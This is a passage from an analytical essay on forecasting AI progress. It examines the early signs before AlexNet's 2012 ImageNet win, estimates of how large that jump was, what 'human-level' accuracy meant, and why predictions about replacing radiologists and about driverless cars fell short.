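| February 2012 | Handwritten Chinese characters | 6.5 | 10.0 | Not reported |
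| July 2012 | ImageNet 2010, top-1 error | 42.4 | 45.7 | Not reported |

The traffic-sign result was the most striking because the network made fewer than half as many mistakes as people did. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's history of the field, calls it the first superhuman result in a controlled contest of visual pattern recognition. But traffic signs are flat, come in a few dozen fixed designs, and are meant to be easy to tell apart. The organisers had also marked where the sign was in each picture. So a vision researcher could reasonably doubt that the method would also recognise dogs and armchairs.

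CIFAR-10 was harder to dismiss because it consisted of small photographs of birds, dogs and lorries. Cireşan and colleagues cut the error from 18.5 to 11.2 percent using the same training pictures as everyone else. Training on shifted copies of those pictures reduced a single network's error from 28 to 20 percent. Convolutional networks were therefore starting to outperform other methods on photographs before anyone had reported a result for one on ImageNet.

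Convolutional network results from the time make Karpathy's April 2011 forecast look weaker. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, he took 80 percent as the best accuracy to date, but a convolutional network had reached 80.5 percent three months earlier. By February 2012, convolutional networks had reached 88.8 percent, near the top of the range he had thought possible.

Success in speech recognition suggested that the approach wasn't limited to small pictures. In 2009, according to Understanding AI, Hinton's group trained a network on Nvidia cards to recognise speech and was surprised by how well it worked. Hinton told an audience of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

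The July 2012 paper on dropout was the clearest advance sign. It reported a top-1 error of 42.4 percent on photographs from the 2010 ImageNet contest, when the best published figure was 45.7 percent. Anyone who read it had about three months' notice that a convolutional network was ahead on this task. They would still have underestimated the margin, because the final version of the network reduced the error to 37.5 percent.

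These signs are easier to see now that we know which method won. The method related to visual words that Karpathy admired had also held a leading score on CIFAR-10, but it didn't win at ImageNet. To judge how well a record on a small test predicted success on large photographs, a forecaster would need to count all the methods that set such records and see how many later succeeded.

### Who expected it

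Sutskever seems to have been the most confident. He told Quartz that he learned about ImageNet in 2011 and realised that Krizhevsky's code could solve it, which he called "a highly non-obvious realization at the time". He said this years after winning, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction from 2011 would be. His decision to spend a year on the contest is better evidence of his confidence.

Hinton had believed in neural networks the longest, but he resisted the idea at first and had to be persuaded. The network needed a person to label every training picture, and he wanted networks that could learn without labels.

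Accounts of opinion elsewhere differ. In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues wrote that layered neural networks were "by community consensus" among the most promising designs for recognising objects. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that vision researchers held almost the opposite view, and that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Both groups built such networks, but they may well be describing different communities. If surveyed in 2011, machine-learning researchers might have been much more hopeful than vision researchers.

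Li, who ran the contest, was one of the doubters. Understanding AI quotes her memoir, in which she remembers neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass" and says she first reacted to the result with disbelief. She had planned to miss the October workshop in Florence where Krizhevsky would present it, but changed her mind and flew from California. After the talk, LeCun called the result a turning point in the history of computer vision. Others at the workshop were impressed but questioned whether other groups could repeat it or whether it would help with detection.

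The doubts about repeating the 2012 result didn't last long. Within months, Google bought the team's new company for $44 million. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks.

In the paper they published that December, the winners wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Results did improve, and by 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three. But the winners later credited additional layers and many technical advances along with better hardware, so waiting wouldn't have been enough.

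They also predicted that training first on unlabelled pictures would help, although they hadn't tried it. Over the next three years, this prediction appeared to be wrong. Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, quotes a review in which LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio concede that purely supervised learning had since overshadowed this approach.

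### Karpathy's essay on the president's toe

On 22 October 2012, the same month as the Florence workshop, Karpathy published a gloomy essay about a photograph. The picture, taken in August 2010, shows Marvin Nicholson, President Obama's trip director, weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas while Obama stands behind him with a toe on the scale (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*).

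In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) listed what a computer would need to know to get the joke. It would need to see that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and recognize the scale from only a few white pixels. It would also need to know that pressing on a scale raises the reading, and that Nicholson can't see or feel the president's foot. It would have to predict that the number will confuse Nicholson, and understand why the men watching find this funny, more so because the culprit is the president.

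Karpathy concluded that the field was "very, very far" from this. In the essay, he mentioned ImageNet as a typical test of the time but did not mention the new result. On his blog's index, he recommends the essay to people "who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

The essay is about scene understanding, so it doesn't contradict AlexNet's result. A program could label the photograph "scale", which would count as correct on ImageNet, without understanding the joke. Two years later, one researcher in Bohannon's article for *Science* still joked that the state of the art in machine vision was a video of a robot trying to make a sandwich and dropping the bread.

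As a forecast, though, the essay is hard to score. Karpathy gave no date and no test, so "very far" could mean five years or fifty. He was most definite about method, rejecting the argument that researchers just needed much more data, a learning algorithm and a few more tricks. That is a fair description of how AlexNet had won that same month, and one of Krizhevsky and colleagues' workshop slides includes the line "More data = good". Karpathy was writing about a much harder task, but he gave no reason why an approach that worked for naming objects would not extend to it.

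He also suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. Today's commercial models that describe and discuss photographs are evidence against this, since they learned without a body, mostly from pictures and text.

Asking a current model to explain the Obama photograph would be a weak test, because Karpathy's explanation of the joke has been on the web since 2012 and the model may have learned it from there. A fairer test would use a new photograph whose joke depends equally on physics and on what each person knows.

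### Why it took until 2012

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern admits that he ignored neural networks and tries to work out whether this was a mistake or bad luck. He argues that a good network needs the right number of layers, the right kind of unit and many other settings, which nobody could calculate in advance, so researchers had to find them by trial and error. In his account, supercomputers could have run the trials years earlier, but no funder would pay for a long series of failures with a method that had a poor record, so the method had to wait until a trial cost almost nothing.

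The trap was worse because a general learning method looks bad at first. With few examples and a slow computer, a researcher gets better results by building knowledge of the problem into the method, as in SIFT. Fewer researchers then work on the general method, so its results stay poor. When hardware finally becomes cheap enough, far more of it is suddenly available than the first success requires. Gwern thinks that if people had known the right techniques from the start, they would have seen gradual progress since the 1980s.

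The rival explanation is that the field could have reached this result earlier but preferred other methods. The rejection of LeCun's paper fits this well, because the reviewers complained that it lacked insight, whatever its scores. LeCun has long objected to that standard. In his reply to a critic, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

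Dotan and Milli (2019) make a more general version of the argument in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. One method may do better with little data and another with a lot, so which one wins depends partly on the test. Researchers committed to a method also tend to favour the tests and equipment that suit it. After 2012 the field moved towards tests with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which neural networks do best. Dotan and Milli reproduce an estimate by OpenAI that the computing used for leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. This faster growth came from people choosing to spend more, rather than from a sudden improvement in chips, and in principle they could have done so earlier.

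The hardware needed for an earlier attempt can be roughly estimated. Cireşan and colleagues put a fast personal computer of 2011 at more than 60,000 times the speed of one from 1991, so speed doubled about every 15 months. At that rate, ordinary processors in 2005 were about 27 times slower than in 2011. If each graphics card was worth 50 processors, replacing Krizhevsky's two cards would have taken 100 processors in 2011 and about 2,700 in 2005. A supercomputer could have supplied that many, but the estimate assumes that they worked together perfectly, and Cireşan and colleagues say that delays in moving data made it impractical to spread this kind of training over many processors.

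A rich laboratory could have afforded one run. But the Toronto team needed a year of work to find a version that won, enough time for about 60 full runs in a row. It is hard to imagine a committee in 2005 giving two graduate students a supercomputer for a year when their first six months of work would only match existing methods. ImageNet didn't exist yet either. This supports gwern's account of the years before about 2007. So does a remark that Cireşan and colleagues made in a January 2011 paper, before there was an AlexNet result to explain. They wrote that computing speed still limited convolutional networks because researchers usually chose their designs by trial and error.

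Schmidhuber would put less weight on the search for techniques. He describes AlexNet as very similar to his group's 2011 system and thinks the 2010 digit record showed that hardware mattered more than new algorithms. He has a stake in this argument, since it gives his group priority. The 6.2 points from dropout also suggest that at least one new technique mattered a great deal on ImageNet. But he and gwern agree that hardware was important. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, also gives computing power and data part of the credit for making deep learning practical.

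Gwern claims that neural networks couldn't have succeeded decades earlier, even if researchers had found the main ideas sooner. This doesn't rule out a shorter delay. Graphics cards became much easier to program around 2007, and Li's photographs were available from 2009. If researchers had taken neural networks seriously, they might have had the result in 2010, or a little earlier if they had also collected the photographs sooner. Their preference for other methods could have delayed the result by a few years, but it probably can't explain why neural networks didn't succeed decades earlier.

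Vision researchers saw digit recognition and CIFAR-10 as toy problems, which helps explain why the ImageNet result surprised people. Neural networks had set records on both, but few researchers changed their minds until the networks won on ImageNet, and then opinion shifted within a year or two. Gwern asks which graph he should have believed, since he can't remember seeing one for neural networks. The best candidate is probably CIFAR-10, where the error of convolutional networks fell from 19.5 to 11.2 percent in thirteen months. The 11.2 percent result came out in February 2012, eight months before the workshop in Florence.

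## How large the jump of 2012 was

LeCun called AlexNet's win a turning point. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equaled only three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. Both judgments can be right, since a modest jump can still be the start of much faster progress. But AI Impacts based its estimate on only three scores, and other reasonable ways of using the contest's results give estimates from almost zero to 17 years.

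### AI Impacts' calculation

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* takes the best top-5 error rates from Russakovsky and colleagues: 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012. The 2012 figure is for the version of AlexNet trained only on the contest's own photographs.

The classification error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier rate, the 9.4-point fall would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet arrived 2.9 years ahead of that trend.

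AI Impacts doubts that raw error is the best scale, because cutting it from 50 to 49 percent is probably much easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. So it repeated the calculation using the base-2 logarithm of the error, which falls by 1 each time the error halves, and the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of photographs a program classifies per mistake. The reciprocal was 3.55 in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012.

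| Scale | Progress, 2010–2011 | Progress, 2011–2012 | Years needed at the old rate | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm | 0.13 halvings | 0.65 halvings | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal | 0.33 photographs per mistake | 2.22 photographs per mistake | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Using the winning entry's 15.3 percent instead raises the three jumps to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. They are still under ten.

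On the raw scale, no program could have made a ten-year jump. A perfect one would have gained 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress at the old rate, for a jump of 9.75 years. To make a ten-year jump, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7 percent with progress measured on the logarithmic scale, or 13.3 percent on the reciprocal one. When scores on a test are improving quickly and the test has a maximum score, there may not be room for a jump worth many years. AI Impacts' finding that AlexNet fell short of ten years is therefore partly a result of the test used.

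### Which results count as the trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points to measure a jump. ImageNet had exactly two before 2012, so that was the first year in which a jump could be measured. AI Impacts acknowledges that two points give no information about the shape of the curve. They also give little information about its slope.

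The runner-up in 2012 used the older methods and had an error of 26.2 percent. The 2010 winner's error was 28.2 percent, so those methods had improved by one point a year. AlexNet's error was 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's, and at that rate the older methods would have needed about ten more years to match it.

One could also argue for a much faster trend, because Xerox, which entered both of the first two contests, reduced its error by 7.8 points. If that was the normal pace, AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points was hardly unusual.

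*Size of AlexNet's jump in years, using an error of 16.4 percent*

| Source of the old rate | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of 2010 and 2011 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Best older method, 2010 and 2012 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Xerox, 2010 and 2011 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The Xerox figures are the easiest to discount, because Xerox was catching up with a leader and the older methods made no further progress in 2012. The top row is the right measure of how much AlexNet should have surprised someone extrapolating from the winners' scores, which were all an observer had in late 2011. The middle row depends on a result that came out at the same time as AlexNet's. It is a better guide to how long the field might have waited if nobody had entered a neural network, although it assumes that the older methods would have kept improving at one point a year.

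### The same scores as a forecast

The scores from 2010 and 2011 can also produce a date for human-level performance. Russakovsky and colleagues later measured a trained person's top-5 error at 5.1 percent. The calculation divides the remaining distance by the old yearly rate:

- On the raw scale, (25.8 − 5.1) ÷ 2.4 = 8.6 years, so programs reach human level around 2020.
- On the logarithmic scale, the error must halve 2.34 times at 0.128 halvings a year. That takes 18 years, until 2029.
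- On the reciprocal scale, programs must go from 3.88 to 19.6 photographs per mistake at 0.33 a year. That takes 48 years, until 2059.

A program's error rate fell below 5.1 percent in early 2015. All three forecasts were too late, by about 5, 14 and 44 years. The raw scale, which AI Impacts considered least plausible, gave the closest date, but that doesn't make it the right scale. Progress had been far slower in the earlier period than it was afterward, and a slow early rate delays the forecast date much more on the other two scales.

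Nobody in 2011 could have made exactly this forecast, because there was no human error rate for ImageNet to use as a target. ImageNet's news page dates the paper with the human comparison to 2 September 2014, by which time the best program already had an error of 6.7 percent. An observer in 2011 would have had to guess how well people do. Karpathy's error of about 6 percent on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10 would have been a sensible starting point and given fairly similar dates.

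The forecast errors are also much larger than the jumps. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet came four years early, but human-level performance came 14 years early. The additional ten years were due to faster progress after 2012. The winning error fell by 8.5 percent of its value between 2010 and 2011, and by 36 percent in 2012. Going by the winning scores in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, it then fell by an average of 36 percent a year over the next two years and by 47 percent in 2015. If the rate had gone back to 8.5 percent a year after AlexNet, programs would not have reached the human level of 5.1 percent until around 2025.

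Redoing the extrapolation in late 2012 with the average rate since 2010 would have given 2014, 2016 and 2023. The logarithmic forecast was now about a year off. But a single new score had moved the reciprocal forecast by 36 years, which is a good reason not to have trusted it.

### What "human level" meant

The standard human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test photographs through an interface that showed each category's name beside a row of 13 example pictures, as *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) explains. The standard figure is the error rate of the labeller who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, because the other practised on 100 and labelled only 258.

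An error of 5.1 percent on 1,500 photographs is about 77 mistakes. With a sample of that size, the labeller's true error rate could easily have been between 4 and 6 percent. The 2014 contest winner, GoogLeNet, had an error of 6.8 percent on the same photographs.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from a group at Microsoft, reported a network with an error of 4.94 percent and claimed that this was the first published result better than a human's. The margin was 0.16 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won that year's contest with an error of 3.57 percent, as the first to beat a human. ResNet's result came later, but its lead over the human labeller was large enough to be convincing.

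The result was convincing, at least on this test. Many of the labeller's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. Some came from not knowing that a category existed, as when a person sees a lamp clearly but forgets that "spotlight" is on the list. Others came from confusing similar kinds of animal, including about 120 breeds of dog. Few people can tell these apart without training, while a network is trained on over a thousand examples of each breed. The Microsoft group said its result didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

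Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They objected to top-5 error partly because ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that detects a turtle can list all five and be sure to include the correct one. Top-1 error is too strict because it accepts only the official label.

They therefore allowed one guess per photograph and accepted any label that applied. To work out which labels applied, three of them reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 programs had made for about 40,000 photographs. About 18 percent of the photographs from the original collection had more than one correct label.

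Five of the researchers then trained as labellers. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, wrote a guide to telling categories apart, and could look at 100 example pictures per category. Each labelled 2,000 photographs over 28 days, with a median of 26 seconds per photograph and a maximum of 40 minutes. Half the photographs came from the original collection and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of the same researchers had helped build by closely following the original procedure.

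*Share of photographs labelled correctly, in percent, from Shankar and colleagues*

| | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| Weakest human labeller | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Best program | 95.5 | 89.6 |

Shankar and colleagues concluded that only the latest programs, from 2020, were on a par with their best labeller. This may overrate the programs. In their statistical test on the original photographs, a gap as large as the one between 97.3 and 95.5 percent would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time, and on the new photographs the best program was about seven points behind. The five labellers were also 3 to 9 percent better than the programs of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy began.

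The labellers had some advantages. They had spent months on the categories, and three of the five had seen the test photographs during the earlier review, though they did not look at them again for six months. But the other two, who had never seen the photographs, also scored slightly higher than the best program on the original set and much higher on the new one. Nearly all the programs' advantage was in recognising animals. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, four of the five people scored above 98 percent on the original photographs, compared with 95 percent for the best program.

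Computers matched people in 2015 if the forecast was about the contest's own score, and at least five years later if it was about naming things in new photographs as reliably as a careful person does. The straight-line forecast of 2020 extrapolated top-5 error, which is the contest's score, so any match with the later date is a coincidence and doesn't make the forecast correct.

Later studies make the lowest error rates even harder to interpret. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes photographs whose official label is wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a finding that nearly half of the programs' apparent remaining mistakes were valid alternative labels, though people could readily identify about 40 percent of the errors as real. Labeling problems matter most on the reciprocal scale, which gives the most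 weight to changes at low error rates, where faulty labels distort the results most. On that scale, a fall from 5 to 4 percent counts as much as a fall from 20 to 10.

### From untrained to trained

A trained labeller is a demanding standard. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people with no special training got between 74 and 89 percent right on the top-5 task, with a median of 81 percent. They had no time limit.

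By this measure, AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 and other programs passed the trained level in 2015. AI Impacts therefore reports that computers took over 14 years to reach the untrained level and three more to reach the trained one. AI Impacts counts from the digit reader LeNet-5 in 1998 but doesn't claim to know when the first working image classifier appeared, so 14 years is best read as a minimum.

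The three years are better documented, but five volunteers are a small and unrepresentative group. The 2011 winner, with 74.2 percent correct, had already matched the weakest of them, and AlexNet, with 84.7 percent, was still behind the best. The programs overtook the five people one by one over several contests, passing the median volunteer in 2012.

Extrapolating the 2010 and 2011 scores to the median volunteer's error of 19 percent gives 2014 on the raw and logarithmic scales and 2015 on the reciprocal scale. These dates are two or three years late, but they nearly agree, whereas the dates for the trained level were almost 40 years apart. The choice of scale matters much more for a distant target than for one just beyond the latest score.

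Anyone who had waited for programs to match an untrained person before taking the trained level seriously would have had about three years' warning.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts studied ImageNet as part of a larger search for sudden technological progress, which it hoped would show how likely such progress is in AI. Grace (2020), one of the study's main researchers, summarises the results for 37 technological trends (the study's main page counts 38). Ten events each produced a jump equal to more than 100 years of earlier progress, and another five produced jumps of between 10 and 100 years. She calls these 15 jumps robust because they clearly departed from an established trend. Another 48 events produced jumps of more than ten years, but the earlier trends were so short or irregular that the jumps might mean little.

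The ten largest jumps in the study include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were then thousands of times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, ImageNet and computer chess, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

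These sizes also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is probably the most useful case for understanding AlexNet. In 1919 a converted bomber made the crossing about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years by AI Impacts' measure. Planes had been improving gradually since 1903, but that progress didn't appear in the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Neural networks had likewise been improving on smaller tests before they appeared in the ImageNet results. Grace thinks that someone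 who tracked rockets separately could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles produced. By the same reasoning, an observer in 2011 would have learned more from neural networks' own results than from the list of ImageNet winners.

Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She suggests expecting more fast progress after a jump, but warns that her observation was quick and needs checking. The relationship is weaker in the other direction, because only 14 of the 20 trends with jumps had a change of pace at the same time. ImageNet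 fits the pattern, although its jump was too small for the list.

AI Impacts found at least one robust jump of over a century in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 percent. This share is probably too high to use as the odds that a new trend will have such a jump, because the researchers looked for technologies that were already suspected of jumping. They gathered around ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for abrupt graphs, then kept the ones with usable data. In an appeal for help quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts asked people to check technologies that others claimed had been discontinuous.

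AI Impacts accordingly treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound. But some of its trends cover only short periods and may have jumped at times the researchers didn't examine. The 12 trends also aren't independent. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, because the study separately counts the tallest structure, the tallest freestanding structure and the tallest structure still standing.

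The 32 percent also includes every trend with a jump at any point in its recorded history, which for buildings is thousands of years. A forecaster usually wants to know about the next decade. Grace gives an average of 0.001 robust century-sized jumps per trend per year, or about 1 percent per decade. Choosing promising cases raises this number, but averaging over long, quiet centuries lowers it, and most of the jumps she found happened after 1800.

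## Predictions for radiology and driving after 2012

In 2011 Karpathy underestimated what programs would soon learn to recognise. After AlexNet, some forecasters expected too much. They saw programs match people on test pictures and concluded that people who interpret pictures for a living would soon be out of work. The best-known forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. Car and technology companies made similar promises about driving.

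### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, according to an essay by a trainee doctor in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

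The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. Looking back, he separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what networks could learn, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do all day and how hospitals work.

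Hinton's prediction has two possible meanings. One is that programs would interpret images better than radiologists. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In that sense, Hinton was right about one disease on one test within about a year.

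The other meaning is that radiologists would stop interpreting images. Hinton described it that way in June 2026, when he said in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he had expected radiologists to no longer be reading scans in about five years. The ten-year version of the prediction runs until late 2026, and radiologists are still reading scans.

The advice depended heavily on the forecast's date. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have qualified just as Hinton's five years ran out. Hospitals offered about 1,100 training posts a year at the time. If they had closed them all for five years, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists, or roughly one in seven of its total. Hospitals kept training radiologists, but the doctor in The New Republic knows at least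 a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### What had happened by 2026

AI programs for radiology multiplied. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

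This count is weak evidence of how well the programs work. For all but 54 of the 1,430, the maker used a streamlined route that mainly requires showing that a device performs as well as one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found registered prospective trials for 34 of 1,357 devices, and for only 0.3 percent of the radiology tools. Such trials set out their plan first and then follow patients.

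Hospitals also wanted more radiologists. The residency match figures in AuntMinnie (2026) add up to 1,129 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2022, 1,208 in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026. Mousa gives the 2025 number as the total for all radiology specialties, but it covers diagnostic radiology alone. Unfilled posts rose from 1 in 2022 to 25 in 2026, which is still only 2 percent of the total. Slides from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, put the number of applicants 15.5 percent below its 2023 level. Fear of AI may have contributed to this drop, but the numbers alone can't show whether it did.

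Mousa puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, gives $571,000 for the same year. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the decade, so by Mousa's figures pay rose about 9 percent after inflation.

Mousa also reports record vacancy rates, which are easy to confuse with those for technologists, the staff who operate the scanners. AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* covers technologists. Between 2023 and 2025, their vacancy rate rose from 17.7 to a record 19.4 percent for CT scanning but fell from 18.1 to 15.6 percent for ordinary X-rays.

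The number of practising radiologists grew by 12 percent between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. This growth roughly kept pace with the population. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 percent after Hinton's forecast, but one famous hospital isn't typical. AI may still have had a small effect, since employment might have grown faster without it, but there was no collapse that would have justified closing the training programmes.

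### From a test score to a hospital

Radiology programs were much narrower than a radiologist's job. Most answer a single question about a single kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules, whereas an ImageNet program chooses among 1,000 labels. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the programs but only a minority of American scans. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover a modest part of a day's work. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan says that the forecasters, who had programs that could recognise a dog or a sailboat, understood computer vision but not radiology.

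Accuracy also falls when a program moves to a different hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points according to Mousa. Torralba and Efros had found the same problem with collections of photographs. Hospitals use different machines and settings. If one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, a network can learn to associate the look of that machine's pictures with disease, which won't help it elsewhere. Yet among programs from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

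Developers usually leave blurred pictures and doubtful diagnoses out of training data, so the programs learn from the easier cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

Test sets can also contain a much higher share of ill people than a hospital sees. Suppose a program catches 95 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. If half the people in the test are ill, 95 percent of its warnings are correct. But if only 1 in 100 is ill, then out of 10,000 people it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so only 16 percent of its warnings are correct. The program's error rates are the same in both situations, but in the second, someone has to check about five false alarms for every real case it finds.

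Radiologists had already seen software do well in trials but not in practice. In trials during the 1990s, programs for finding breast cancer made doctors more accurate. The FDA approved such software in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. The seven clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

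One reason may be that doctors relied on the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer. Programs are much better now, but Knowable Magazine reports that wrong suggestions from AI can still make experienced radiologists far less accurate.

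A program that outscores a doctor doesn't necessarily make the doctor redundant. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist interviewed by Knowable Magazine, imagines a program that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 5 percent of the 10 percent that radiologists miss, or one nodule in 200. Real mistakes overlap more, because some nodules are hard for everyone to find, but a hospital that wanted the fewest misses would still use both.

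### Liability, other work and demand

Better programs would remove only some of these obstacles. A program that works without a doctor must meet a much stricter standard at the FDA, including proof that it will reject scans it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few programs that have met this standard. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and sends poor photographs to a specialist.

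Hospitals also need insurance, but malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients. The maker of IDx-DR solved this by agreeing to cover the damages itself when clinics follow the instructions. By contrast, a single mistake in moderating social media usually does little harm, and Mousa reports that machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram.

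It isn't clear how much of the delay is due to American rules. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a gap between the AI programs available in the United States and those available in Europe. If American rules were the main obstacle, European radiologists should by now be spending noticeably less time reading each scan.

Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Hinton admits he didn't know this. He told Big Technology that his model of a radiologist was a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job that was only reading scans. After the conference, Gans and his co-authors looked into radiologists' work for a book and listed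 five roles that people would keep for at least the short and medium term.

But other work can't by itself explain why the number of radiologists grew. Suppose a program makes reading s times as fast and everything else takes as long as before. The time a radiologist needs per scan, as a share of the old time, is then

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ s

If reading becomes twice as fast, a radiologist's total time per scan falls to 82 percent of its current level, so one radiologist can handle 22 percent more scans. If reading takes no time at all, total time falls to 64 percent, and one radiologist can handle 56 percent more. Hospitals would then need about a third fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. Demand would fall further for the many radiologists who now work from home and do little except read.

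Whether jobs disappear therefore depends on whether the number of scans grows, as it has before. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner.

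The first reason Hinton gave in 2026 for why his prediction was bad was that people get more scans as AI makes reading them cheaper. This effect may become important later, but it can't explain much of the growth so far. A 2024 investigation that Mousa cites estimated that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and many programs save little time. One of the better ones, at the Mayo Clinic, measures the volume of a kidney and saves a doctor 15 to 30 minutes per examination. The American College of Radiology attributes the rising number of scans to an ageing population, new technology and unnecessary scanning, all of which would have increased demand even without AI.

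### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driving went wrong in a similar way, although some of them have since come closer to being fulfilled.

| Forecaster and date | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Volunteers near Phoenix rode with a safety driver in 2017; public rides without one began in October 2020 |
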